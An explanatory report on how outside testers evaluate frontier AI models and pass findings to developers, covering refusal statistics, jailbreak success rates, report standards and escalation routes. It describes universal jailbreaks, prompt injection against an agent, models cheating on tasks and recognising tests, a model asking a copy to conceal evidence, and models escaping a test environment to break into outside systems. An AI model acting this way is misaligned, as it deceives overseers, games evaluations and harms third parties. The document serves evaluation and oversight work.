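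Experts are too slow and expensive to read tens of thousands of answers, so models now do much of the grading. SecureBio used a panel of models to identify "soft" refusals, in which the tested model answers without saying anything substantive, and counted these as refusals along with outright blocks. In its earlier work on GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio had noted that the answers not counted as refusals varied a good deal in how dangerous they were. OpenAI's jailbreak tests use a stricter standard, based on whether the answer meaningfully helps someone cause harm.

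When four private firms attacked Astra's safeguards, OpenAI first checked whether an attack produced forbidden answers. It then checked whether the model could still do skilled work while under attack, because getting past a safeguard sometimes makes a model worse at the task. For cybersecurity, the second check meant running the model on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws. This is a sensible way to judge severity, but the firms may have found jailbreaks that produced forbidden, poor-quality answers and still reported a clean result.

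A small change to a grading rule can greatly alter a score. After OpenAI published its GPT-5 system card, Apollo Research adopted a stricter definition of deception in one coding environment. GPT-5's covert-action rate there fell from 57% to 2.1%, although the model had not changed. Apollo disclosed the revision, and the overall rate of 2.46% reflects it. If a tester does not publish its grading rule, readers cannot tell whether a low rate is due to the model's behavior or to lenient grading.

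### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester sends a model 300 harmful requests and it complies with none. The measured compliance rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher, because the tester may have been lucky.

The size of that doubt is easy to calculate if the requests are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. Call the true compliance rate *p*. The model refuses any one request with probability 1 − *p*, so it refuses all 300 with probability (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

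(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A model that refuses all 300 test requests could still comply with about 1% of similar requests. Testers can estimate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of requests. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they would need the model to refuse about 3,000 requests without exception, and it is hard to write, send and grade that many in the week or less that outsiders often get.

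The calculation fails if the requests are too similar. A tester might write 10 scenarios and reword each of them 30 times. If the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, the tester effectively has 10 observations, and the upper bound is about 26%. Real tests usually fall between this case and one with 300 independent requests. In Apollo's auditor test, stating the goal more strongly raised GPT-5's rate of lying sevenfold, so hundreds of runs without a lie under the weaker wording would have been poor evidence about the stronger one.

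The bound also does not cover requests unlike those in the sample, and a criminal can choose a topic, language or phrasing that the testers did not try. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In 14% of Apollo's samples, GPT-5 showed signs of recognising that someone was testing its honesty or ethics, and Apollo could not rule out that it behaved worse elsewhere. More samples of the same kind would not fix either problem.

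### Measuring how hard a model is to jailbreak

Compliance tests mostly use requests worded as an ordinary person might word them. To measure how often a determined attacker gets past a model's refusals, testers use the attack success rate. This can mean the share of individual attempts that succeed, or the share of targets on which at least one of several attempts succeeds. The second figure can be far higher, so testers have to state which one they are reporting and how many attempts they allowed.

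Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 63% of the time. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts will therefore probably fail against someone willing to try 100 times. The tester could not rule out a model this weak from the clean run of 300 requests described above.

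Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions could hijack Astra when attackers could try repeatedly. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt against Astra had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6%, and at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 45% of the time. The real rate for 100 attempts is probably lower, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and once the easy ones have been broken, further attempts mostly go into the hard ones.

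Attempts may also not be independent because people learn from each refusal, so a tenth attempt may be better than the first. OpenAI simulates this with automated attackers that adjust their approach over a conversation. If the attacker is allowed *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. A developer's other defences can reduce the attacker's chances. OpenAI can restrict or ban an account that keeps probing, which might stop the attacker long before the hundredth attempt, at least until they open another account.

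OpenAI acknowledged in its August card that, when a test allows many attempts, the strict pass mark requires the grader to be right every time. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, a model that gives only harmless answers has a 63% chance of appearing to fail over 100 attempts. OpenAI called its August results "directional rather than definitive".

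Attacks are not at all independent when they share a universal jailbreak, one method that works on many different requests. UK AISI's experts found one for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to OpenAI, it produced forbidden content across the malicious requests the company had supplied, including in longer, multi-step tasks. After that discovery, an average success rate over many separate attacks would have been a poor measure of the danger, because an attacker who had the method would not have needed to start afresh with each request. The finding describes GPT-5.5's safeguards at the time of the test, since developers try to fix the jailbreaks that testers report.

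GPT-5.6 Sol's results show the difference between compliance and resistance to attack most clearly. Sol safely handled 94.3% of OpenAI's severe biology requests, but when the requests came as jailbreaks it resisted only 10.3%, compared with 98.2% for Astra. On cybersecurity jailbreaks, Sol resisted 59.0% (95% confidence interval 53.9 to 64.1) and Astra 91.5% (88.4 to 94.4).

Sampling error cannot explain gaps that large, but the design of the test explains part of them. OpenAI used a fixed collection of attacks that other AI models had written specifically to defeat its earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. Astra had been trained against similar attacks, although OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of that training, to check that the improvement carried over. Astra's 98% success rate therefore doesn't measure how often it would resist a new attacker who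 set out to defeat it.

The test also left out the filters that surround the model in the finished product. This matters more for Sol, because OpenAI says it concentrated on those filters for GPT-5.6 and put more work into the model's own refusals for Astra. The gap between the two products is therefore probably smaller than between the bare models.

None of these percentages directly measures the effort an attack takes. A more useful answer to the third question would give the skill, time and money a successful attack required. OpenAI's playbook recommends reporting the expected cost of each success, since an attack that rarely works may still be worthwhile if attempts are cheap. It also warns that an unrealistically large budget can make a weakness look worse than it is. Few published results meet this standard. Anthropic, for instance, reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity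 jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but how reassuring that is depends on how hard people looked.

OpenAI estimated that one portion of its own automated attacks on Astra used 200,000 hours of computing, measured in hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. That figure counts only the work done by the model under attack. The attackers could also read Astra's private reasoning and the internal rules of its safeguards, which no customer can see. They found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploiting software flaws, and OpenAI added defences against them.

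## How do testers report a problem to the developer?

Testers often tell the developer about a serious problem before they write a formal report. They may first mention it in a chat message, then discuss it on a call with the developer's researchers. An interim report, a final report and a short summary in the system card can follow. Developers and testers agree on these steps case by case, and many findings don't go through all of them.

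### From the first message to the system card

The first message should include at least a transcript and the name of the checkpoint so that the developer's staff can reproduce the problem. Labenz had to send screenshots after OpenAI's staff failed to reproduce his jailbreaks.

In 2025, OpenAI hired 19 testers with doctorates in biology to look for jailbreaks in GPT-5 over ten days. They discussed their work in a Slack channel, where they could build on each other's discoveries, and reported 46 possible jailbreaks, about one for every eight hours of work. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), most reports included some forbidden content, but only three contained specific information of practical use in developing a biological weapon. OpenAI said its filters would have blocked all three.

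Regular calls suit problems that take several attempts to fix. From May to August 2025, UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse that OpenAI was preparing for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again, sometimes using a configuration that OpenAI had built to follow up an earlier result. The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). If UK AISI had saved everything for a final report, OpenAI could not have tested its fixes this way before the launch.

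An interim report gives the developer the tester's conclusions so far. METR sent OpenAI one about GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the release, according to an online comment by Lucas Sato of METR. A company can postpone a launch or adjust a filter in six days, but it can hardly retrain a large model and test it again.

METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose the risks it had studied, such as speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold or operating on its own outside human control. But METR noted that if it had found such a risk, the best time to act would have passed before it received access. A company can use a dangerous model internally, or have it stolen, long before releasing it.

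Evaluators can draft much of the final report before they see the model. In 2024, UK AISI described writing, reviewing and approving its experiments and a draft report in advance, including the kinds of headline claims it expected to make. This saves time during the test and makes it harder to change the method to suit the results. But a draft written in advance has no section for a problem nobody expected.

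The system card usually contains only a summary of testers' findings. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it reports outside assessors' findings in its cards "where possible and relevant". In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI wrote that two outside groups had reported 47 findings about hidden instructions hijacking ChatGPT, and that "10 notable issues" were identified from them. Readers cannot tell whether the other 37 were duplicates, mistakes or real but minor problems.

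A summary can also go out of date. The GPT-5 card gives Apollo's original estimate that the model acted deceptively in roughly 4% of runs. Apollo later tightened its grading and reported 2.46%. OpenAI added a new section to the card in April 2026 but did not update the figure.

### Urgent findings and dangerous details

Testers report urgent findings immediately rather than waiting for the next meeting. In July 2025, CAISI discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. It first thought the product's other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. It then combined the flaws with hidden instructions that hijacked the model, which produced an attack that worked about half the time. The attacker could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. ChatGPT Agent was already on sale, so real users were at risk. CAISI reported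 the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

If CAISI had reported its first impression as a final assessment, OpenAI might have treated the flaws as unimportant. A tester can report a possible danger early and still say that its severity is uncertain.

Some urgent reports are about tests that have gone wrong. On 29 July 2026, Irregular told OpenAI that a configuration mistake had let models reach the public internet during a hacking exercise. One model had broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. UK AISI had a similar problem the same week. It had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools, but some used real outside accounts and services in ways it had not authorised. UK AISI detected the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August.

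OpenAI (2026) did not criticise the six-day delay, but it promised to establish clearer procedures for notifying it of incidents and escalating them. Some of that time may have gone into working out what had happened, since only two of the 19 incidents involved an OpenAI model.

Reports about biology pose a different problem, because a full description of a successful jailbreak could help someone repeat it. UK AISI restricts sensitive information to named groups of staff who need it, and uses code names for each major AI company and each pre-release test. OpenAI wrote a full internal report on GPT-5's biological safeguards for the group that advises on releases, and published a summary that left out details that might help an attacker.

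When developers withhold details from their public reports, readers can't check the most worrying evidence. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers show those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include its statement in the public report. Readers would still have to trust that body, but they would no longer depend on the developer's word alone.

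Testers also keep some information secret from developers. UK AISI wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests, and it does not reveal its full methods to them. When it reports a problem, it therefore has to give the developer enough detail to fix the problem without revealing the whole test.

### What a usable report contains

Two published guides cover most of what a developer needs from a report. The first is OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026. OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders report on its models, but most of its advice would make both damaging and favourable reports more convincing. The second is STREAM, a checklist of 28 criteria that McCaslin and colleagues, some of whom work at METR and SecureBio, developed after consulting 23 experts. They wrote it for public reports on chemical and biological tests, but most of the criteria also apply to private reports and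 other dangers.

A report should begin by stating what kind of claim it supports, as OpenAI's playbook asks. McCaslin and colleagues add that it should state which results would have shown the model was dangerous and which would have ruled that out. Otherwise, a developer can call almost any score acceptable after seeing it.

The developer also needs to know the exact version of the model, its settings and which safeguards were on. Former OpenAI staff have complained that the company tested early checkpoints instead of the versions it released, according to Outsource Accelerator's coverage of a Financial Times investigation. Test results from an early checkpoint may not hold for the released version, whether or not they show a problem.

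The version of the test can be just as important. In its report on o3, OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio used a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%, an improvement that didn't show up on the easier version.

Evaluators should report how hard they tried, including the number of attempts, the time and the computing cost. They should also describe the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and memory and lets it work through a task in many steps. For its universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, UK AISI built a custom harness that kept applying the attack throughout a conversation, even after the safeguards blocked a message. A report containing only the attack's wording would have made the attack look weaker than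 it was.

The evidence should include a sample question and answer, the number of questions and runs, and a comparison with human experts or an explanation of why there isn't one. Evaluators also need to check whether anything distorted the score. OpenAI lists three common causes besides refusals and deliberate underperformance. The model may have seen the answers in training or found them online. The task may be broken, for example if a file is missing or the answer key is wrong. Or the model may have cheated, which researchers call *reward hacking*. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified successful runs that involved cheating.

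Automated checks can miss things a person would notice. METR used a model to search 789 of GPT-5's runs for deliberate underperformance and found no clear evidence of it. When METR's staff read some of the reasoning themselves, they saw that GPT-5 sometimes noted that it was being tested and changed its approach. It also identified one task as a well-known METR challenge.

Judging severity usually requires knowledge of the whole product. Testers on Gray Swan's platform made 28,367 attempts to get biological weapons information from GPT-5 and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports. OpenAI grouped these into six types, examined ten examples of each, and concluded that its filter would have stopped 58 of the 60 and that the other two were grading mistakes. The testers had found real weaknesses in the model, but on this evidence few if any of their attacks would have extracted dangerous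 information from the finished product. A tester who cannot see the product's defences should describe what the attack achieved without judging how it would affect the product.

Finally, the report should give the uncertainty in its results and describe any important disagreement about what they mean. Published reports often fall short of these standards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, which all three researchers had helped to write. All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. For example, none included a sample question or described the evidence that would overturn its conclusions. The developers published the reports before STREAM existed, and may have given more detail to outside bodies in private.

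OpenAI's playbook does not explain how evaluators should test a model's tendency to misbehave, as opposed to its abilities or safeguards. Testers who find that a model deceives people therefore have fewer agreed guidelines for reporting it.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting individual flaws in AI systems. It is for anyone who finds a flaw, including people without a contract with the developer. The form has fields for the system and version, the time the flaw appeared, a description, the policy it seems to violate, the people it could affect, its severity and how common it is likely to be. Other fields depend on the kind of flaw. For example, someone reporting a security vulnerability would supply a working demonstration, and someone reporting real harm would describe the incident. Because one flaw can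 affect several companies' models, Longpre and colleagues also want a central body to pass reports on to every developer concerned.

Software companies already handle security flaws in a similar way. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of ordinary security vulnerabilities within three business days and asks the people who find them to keep them private while it works on a fix. It directs reports of AI safety problems to separate channels.

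### One finding, written twice

Suppose a tester is trying out an assistant that manages people's calendars. A hurried report might read:

> The new model is bad at following instructions. It deleted things from a calendar when it wasn't supposed to. This is a serious safety issue and you should fix it before launch.

A more useful report of the same invented finding might read:

> Checkpoint C14 sometimes deletes appointments without asking first, although its instructions require it to. We tested it at the medium reasoning setting with all release filters on. Two of us spent two days on this and ran 20 made-up calendars 10 times each. The model deleted something without asking in 18 of 200 runs, compared with 2 of 200 for your current public model in the same set-up. Fifteen of the 18 came from the four calendars with overlapping appointments. We read the transcripts of every deletion and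 left out two where our instructions were ambiguous. The model's reasoning showed no sign that it suspected a test. Users can restore appointments for 30 days, so we rate the severity as low, but we haven't tested whether the model also deletes files. Our calendars have more overlaps than most people's, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower than 9%. We attach the transcripts and the test code.

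A manager who receives the first report cannot tell whether the problem affects the version due for release, how often it happens or whether users could undo the damage. The manager could delay the launch based on one person's impression, or ignore the report. Most likely they would write back with questions, and the answers might take days.

With the second report, an engineer could rerun the four calendars that afternoon. The model deleted something in 15 of the 40 runs with overlapping appointments and in only 3 of the other 160, so the overlaps are an obvious place to look for the cause. Without retraining the model, the company could make the calendar software require confirmation before any deletion, and it could ask the testers to test the model on files next. The manager might also decide to launch anyway, since users can restore what they lose. The testers might disagree with that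 decision, but both sides would have the same facts.

### How much time testers have

The second report took two days of testing and a careful reading of the transcripts, and outside testers do not always have time for both. In 2024, even UK AISI's lightest tests took one to two weeks, including quality checks and the report.

*OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarizes an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people, each either an OpenAI employee or an outside tester, according to *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (TechBriefly, 2025). Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 and discovered some of its worrying abilities only after two months. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a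 good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

Some testers had more than a few days. According to The Decoder, METR spent three weeks evaluating o3, which OpenAI released that month. METR also had three weeks for GPT-5 that summer, while the nonprofit FAR.AI spent 80 hours over one week attacking GPT-5's safeguards. In 2026, Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. These testers did different jobs, so the figures don't prove that testing time is still falling, but all are far shorter than the six months that GPT-4 received.

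Reporting the effort spent is especially important when tests are short. In 80 hours of work, FAR.AI's specialists did not find a jailbreak that got past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards and still produced high-quality answers. That result is useful, but shortening it to "no jailbreak found" would be misleading. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to disclose how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before release. Even a good report is unlikely to influence a launch if testing ends the night before.

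### Reporting that a measurement failed

More time does not always produce a usable number. METR could not get one for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated so often.

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, so a strong model's score depends heavily on the longest tasks. Suppose a model attempts ten of these tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 30% and the model's horizon is shorter than these tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer. If the evaluator excludes the four runs with cheating, the model has solved three of six, so its horizon equals the length of these tasks.

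METR calculated Sol's time horizon in all three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for behavior such as packaging an exploit in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

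METR gave all three results for Sol and called none of them robust. It could have published only 11.3 hours with a footnote, since its standard practice is to count cheating as failure. A single figure would have been easier to compare with earlier models, but it would have hidden how much the estimate depended on the scoring. Sol's highest estimate was more than 20 times its lowest, whereas disqualifying the cheating had roughly halved the estimate for GPT-5.4.

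METR also warned that the wording of its tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate may not carry over to other settings. It still treated the cheating as a finding about the model. In some of the internal incidents that OpenAI had disclosed to METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found this somewhat reassuring. The misbehaviour was fairly obvious, and OpenAI had caught and disclosed it, which suggested that the company would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer of these signs, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A report that found little misbehaviour in the next model would therefore be hard to interpret. According to METR, testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell a well-behaved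 model from one that hides its misbehaviour, and ordinary pre-release testing does not provide that access.

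## Who in the company hears the findings, and who can stop a release?

Outside testers can advise a company against releasing a model, as Apollo did with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but the company makes the decision. A tester's report normally goes first to the staff who arranged the test. If those staff can't delay the launch, they have to pass a serious finding on to someone who can.

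The companies' safety frameworks describe parts of this route. Twelve companies published frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that new laws increasingly use them to hold the companies to account. But the companies promise little in them about outside testers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), quotes three of the frameworks. OpenAI says it will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". Anthropic says it will have tests conducted "internally and by external parties as appropriate", and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, says it also uses outside evaluations "as appropriate".

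Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and a 2026 Illinois law requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. But a requirement to allow outside testing does not by itself oblige a company to show the testers' report to its chief executive.

### The route at OpenAI

A small group of OpenAI staff manages the company's relations with outside assessors. One of them is Lama Ahmad, the company's "frontier assurances lead", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

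The next step is review by the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, this group recommends which safeguards a model needs before release. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI may not release it until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. At the Critical threshold, the company must do so while it is still developing the model. Leadership must follow these rules, but it also judges whether the company has met them.

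OpenAI says that third-party assessments help inform its release decisions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how its practices fit new Californian and European rules and describes risk assessments that draw on experts inside and outside the company. Neither statement requires anyone to give the Safety Advisory Group a tester's full report. A manager could summarise a ten-page warning in one line of a presentation and still truthfully say the warning had informed the decision.

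In November 2026, OpenAI described its release reviews in more detail in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by employees and release to the public. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or hold back the release. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

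The word "may" suggests that some decisions never reach the group. The timing of outside tests matters too. OpenAI commits to outside testing of its most capable models in the last stage, before public release. By then employees have been using the model for real work, with access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI describes the move to this kind of use as a major change in risk. A tester who finds a dangerous tendency just before launch might still keep it from reaching customers, but the company would already have been exposed.

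Once someone at OpenAI orders a research model halted, a central system stops its output within 35 seconds. Deciding to halt it can take much longer. When a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September 2026, OpenAI's own monitoring, rather than an outside tester, detected it within 15 minutes. A person began checking three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

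### The board committee

The Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to overrule management. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

The committee has used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also said the committee had often asked for more information before completing a review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes this testimony as limited evidence that the nonprofit is trying to do its job. The evidence is more persuasive because it comes from a critic, but the quoted testimony doesn't show whether an outside tester's findings prompted either request.

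One of the committee's two weaknesses as a place to take a warning is that it hears mainly from the people whose decisions it oversees. Under the 2024 arrangements, company leaders brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. The board member in the GPT-4 case had a similar problem.

The committee's independence is also in doubt. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), published by critics of the company's restructuring, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. The committee is better placed to resist commercial pressure because its chair has no seat on the company's board, but most of the directors it might need to persuade also have duties to investors.

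The table shows how far OpenAI's published rules ensure that outside findings reach each step.

| Who at OpenAI | Role in a release | Outside findings |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who work with testers | Arrange the tests and receive the results | Go to them directly |
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends safeguards | May inform its advice |
| Chief executive or a designated person | Approves or rejects the advice | May inform the decision |
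| Safety and Security Committee | Oversees the decision and can delay the release | Leaders must brief it on safety evaluations, with no separate duty to pass on outsiders' reports |

These arrangements are also changing. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had tested whether its models could help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, and moved the work to other groups. Goryachev (2026) reports this in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, citing the Financial Times. The same week, the company said it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Testers who had worked with the old team may have had to find out who now handled their reports.

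### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's designated official for these matters is the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company also has an oversight body outside management, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the company's board.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gave the release decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Before releasing a model, they had to share their decision and any feedback from outside experts with the board and the Trust, but they didn't need the consent of either. This duty to inform was firmer than anything in OpenAI's statements about outside findings. Anthropic replaced this version in 2026, and the newer policy still lets the company judge when outside tests are appropriate.

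Anthropic also lets outsiders comment more publicly on its reasoning, through METR's published reviews of its risk reports. METR lists two reviews of different parts of the August 2026 report, published in October and November. The November review covered the use of AI to speed up Anthropic's own research, and NPR reported that it led to calls for new regulation. A chief executive is likely to hear about a finding that politicians are discussing, even if no one in the company passes it on. Testers can use this route only for findings they are free to publish.

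Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached a danger threshold could go on general release only after an internal governance body had judged the case for its safety adequate. The framework's promise to use outside evaluations "as appropriate" gives testers no right to address that body. In early 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's review of the risks from AI systems used inside companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, but the review was not part of deciding whether to release a particular model.

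### Four ways to escalate a concern

Escalation means taking a concern to someone with more authority than the person who first received it. Labenz had to improvise a way to do this. Charnock and colleagues describe four arrangements that a company and its evaluators could agree on in advance: no formal route, a named senior employee, an independent oversight body, or a government body.

Without a formal route for findings, the evaluator reports to the company, which handles them through its usual procedures. This is the easiest arrangement for a company to accept because it doesn't commit the company to any particular response. It can work well when the company wants to fix the problem. During METR's first assessment inside Anthropic, the company corrected one serious bug in less than 24 hours. But Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's public report describes no formal process that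 would have applied if Anthropic had refused. They conclude that there appears to have been none, although METR and Anthropic may have had a private understanding. The quick repair is evidence that Anthropic was willing to act on that occasion, but an evaluator with a less welcome finding might have had nowhere else to take it.

Evaluators must give their findings to a named senior employee who is responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. That person has to review the findings and oversee the company's response. This prevents a concern from staying with the team whose work the evaluator has criticised, and it fits easily into an existing company. If OpenAI had had such a person in 2022, its staff could have told Labenz whom to approach.

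This arrangement is weak because the person still works for the company. They may want to play down an embarrassing finding, or they may take it seriously but lack the authority to delay an expensive launch. The more a repair would cost, the more likely they are to need support from more senior staff.

If the senior employee doesn't resolve a serious concern, it goes to an oversight body, such as the board or Anthropic's Trust. This gives the tester a second hearing, but whether it helps depends on how independent the body is and what it can compel management to do. OpenAI's committee can delay a release, which makes it more useful to a tester than a body that can only give advice.

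It is also hard to specify when a concern should go to the oversight body. Suppose an evaluator reports that a safeguard misses one dangerous request in 20, and the safety officer replies that another filter will catch it. The officer considers the matter closed, but the evaluator has tested the other filter and disagrees. If only the officer can refer cases to the oversight body, the concern goes no further. But if evaluators can refer anything, the oversight body may have to settle technical disputes every week. Charnock and colleagues leave the exact threshold open. A reasonable compromise would be to let evaluators go to the oversight body directly, but require them to explain in writing why the officer's answer was inadequate.

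Evaluators who have finished their work may not know that a concern is unresolved. They might discover at the next assessment, months later, that the company never made the fix it had promised.

Charnock and colleagues would reserve reporting to a government body for exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety that the company's own oversight has failed to address. They acknowledge that companies may be unwilling to accept this while participation is voluntary.

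For now, they recommend combining the two middle arrangements, so that all findings go to a named senior employee and serious or unresolved ones also go to an oversight body. The company would also publish which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out and why it rejects any others. Publishing the reasons for rejection might matter as much as the formal route, because an executive who has to explain a refusal in public has a reason to read the recommendation first.

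### Bringing evaluators into the company

An escalation route is useful only to testers who know enough to use it. Testers who see only a finished model can't tell whether staff ignored an earlier warning or whether the company follows its written procedure for approving a release. They also may not know who decides whether to release the model.

In an *embedded assessment*, evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. They can interview the engineers who run a safety system, read records of past incidents and attend the meetings where managers decide what to do. Charnock and colleagues say that this can reveal whether decisions about releases and incidents follow the written process. Evaluators can also ask the person who knows the answer directly, without waiting for a contact to relay the question.

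METR carried out the first such assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company, and found several vulnerabilities Anthropic had not known about. METR described some of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without detailed knowledge of the company's infrastructure. An outsider who could test only the model would have had little chance of finding them.

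The second followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the models' behavior. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), focuses mainly on 7 to 13 July.

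OpenAI originally agreed to two days, then allowed two more visits so that the investigators could clarify questions and address weaknesses in earlier versions of the report. The investigators asked how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them and requested a more complete set of transcripts. Being able to ask such questions and request more data is the main practical advantage of working on site, since an evaluator with a fixed set of files might never learn that something was missing.

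The investigators could not query the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They arrived after the break-in, so their findings could only help prevent future break-ins.

Both companies' chief executives then made larger promises. Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host an outside review team with "ongoing access", including desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its internal risk assessors. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the idea in general terms. Charnock and colleagues do not mention a similar statement from Google's leadership.

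### Secrets, costs and friendly evaluators

Companies' most obvious worry is that evaluators will learn their secrets. People who work in an office overhear conversations and pick up how engineers solve problems, and a contract can't make them forget what they learned. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can limit what evaluators see and take away by giving them company laptops and keeping them away from unrelated work. A contract could also bar evaluators from joining a competitor for a time. With strict enough terms, they argue, an evaluator might be a smaller risk than an employee who can go straight to a competitor.

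Working on site can protect secrets better than remote testing, because the company doesn't have to send sensitive material to someone else's computers, which attackers could target. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public AI models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses, although METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

Companies may also worry about embarrassment. Evaluators may discover that a safeguard the company has praised in public doesn't work, and a court could order the evaluators to hand over their records. Companies that never let anyone in avoid this risk, so a voluntary system penalises the more open ones. Charnock and colleagues largely accept this. They suggest letting companies correct factual errors and publish a reply, but say that the possibility of bad news is part of the purpose of an assessment. Their argument is sound but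 unlikely to persuade a company that has something to hide, which is a reason to make assessments compulsory eventually.

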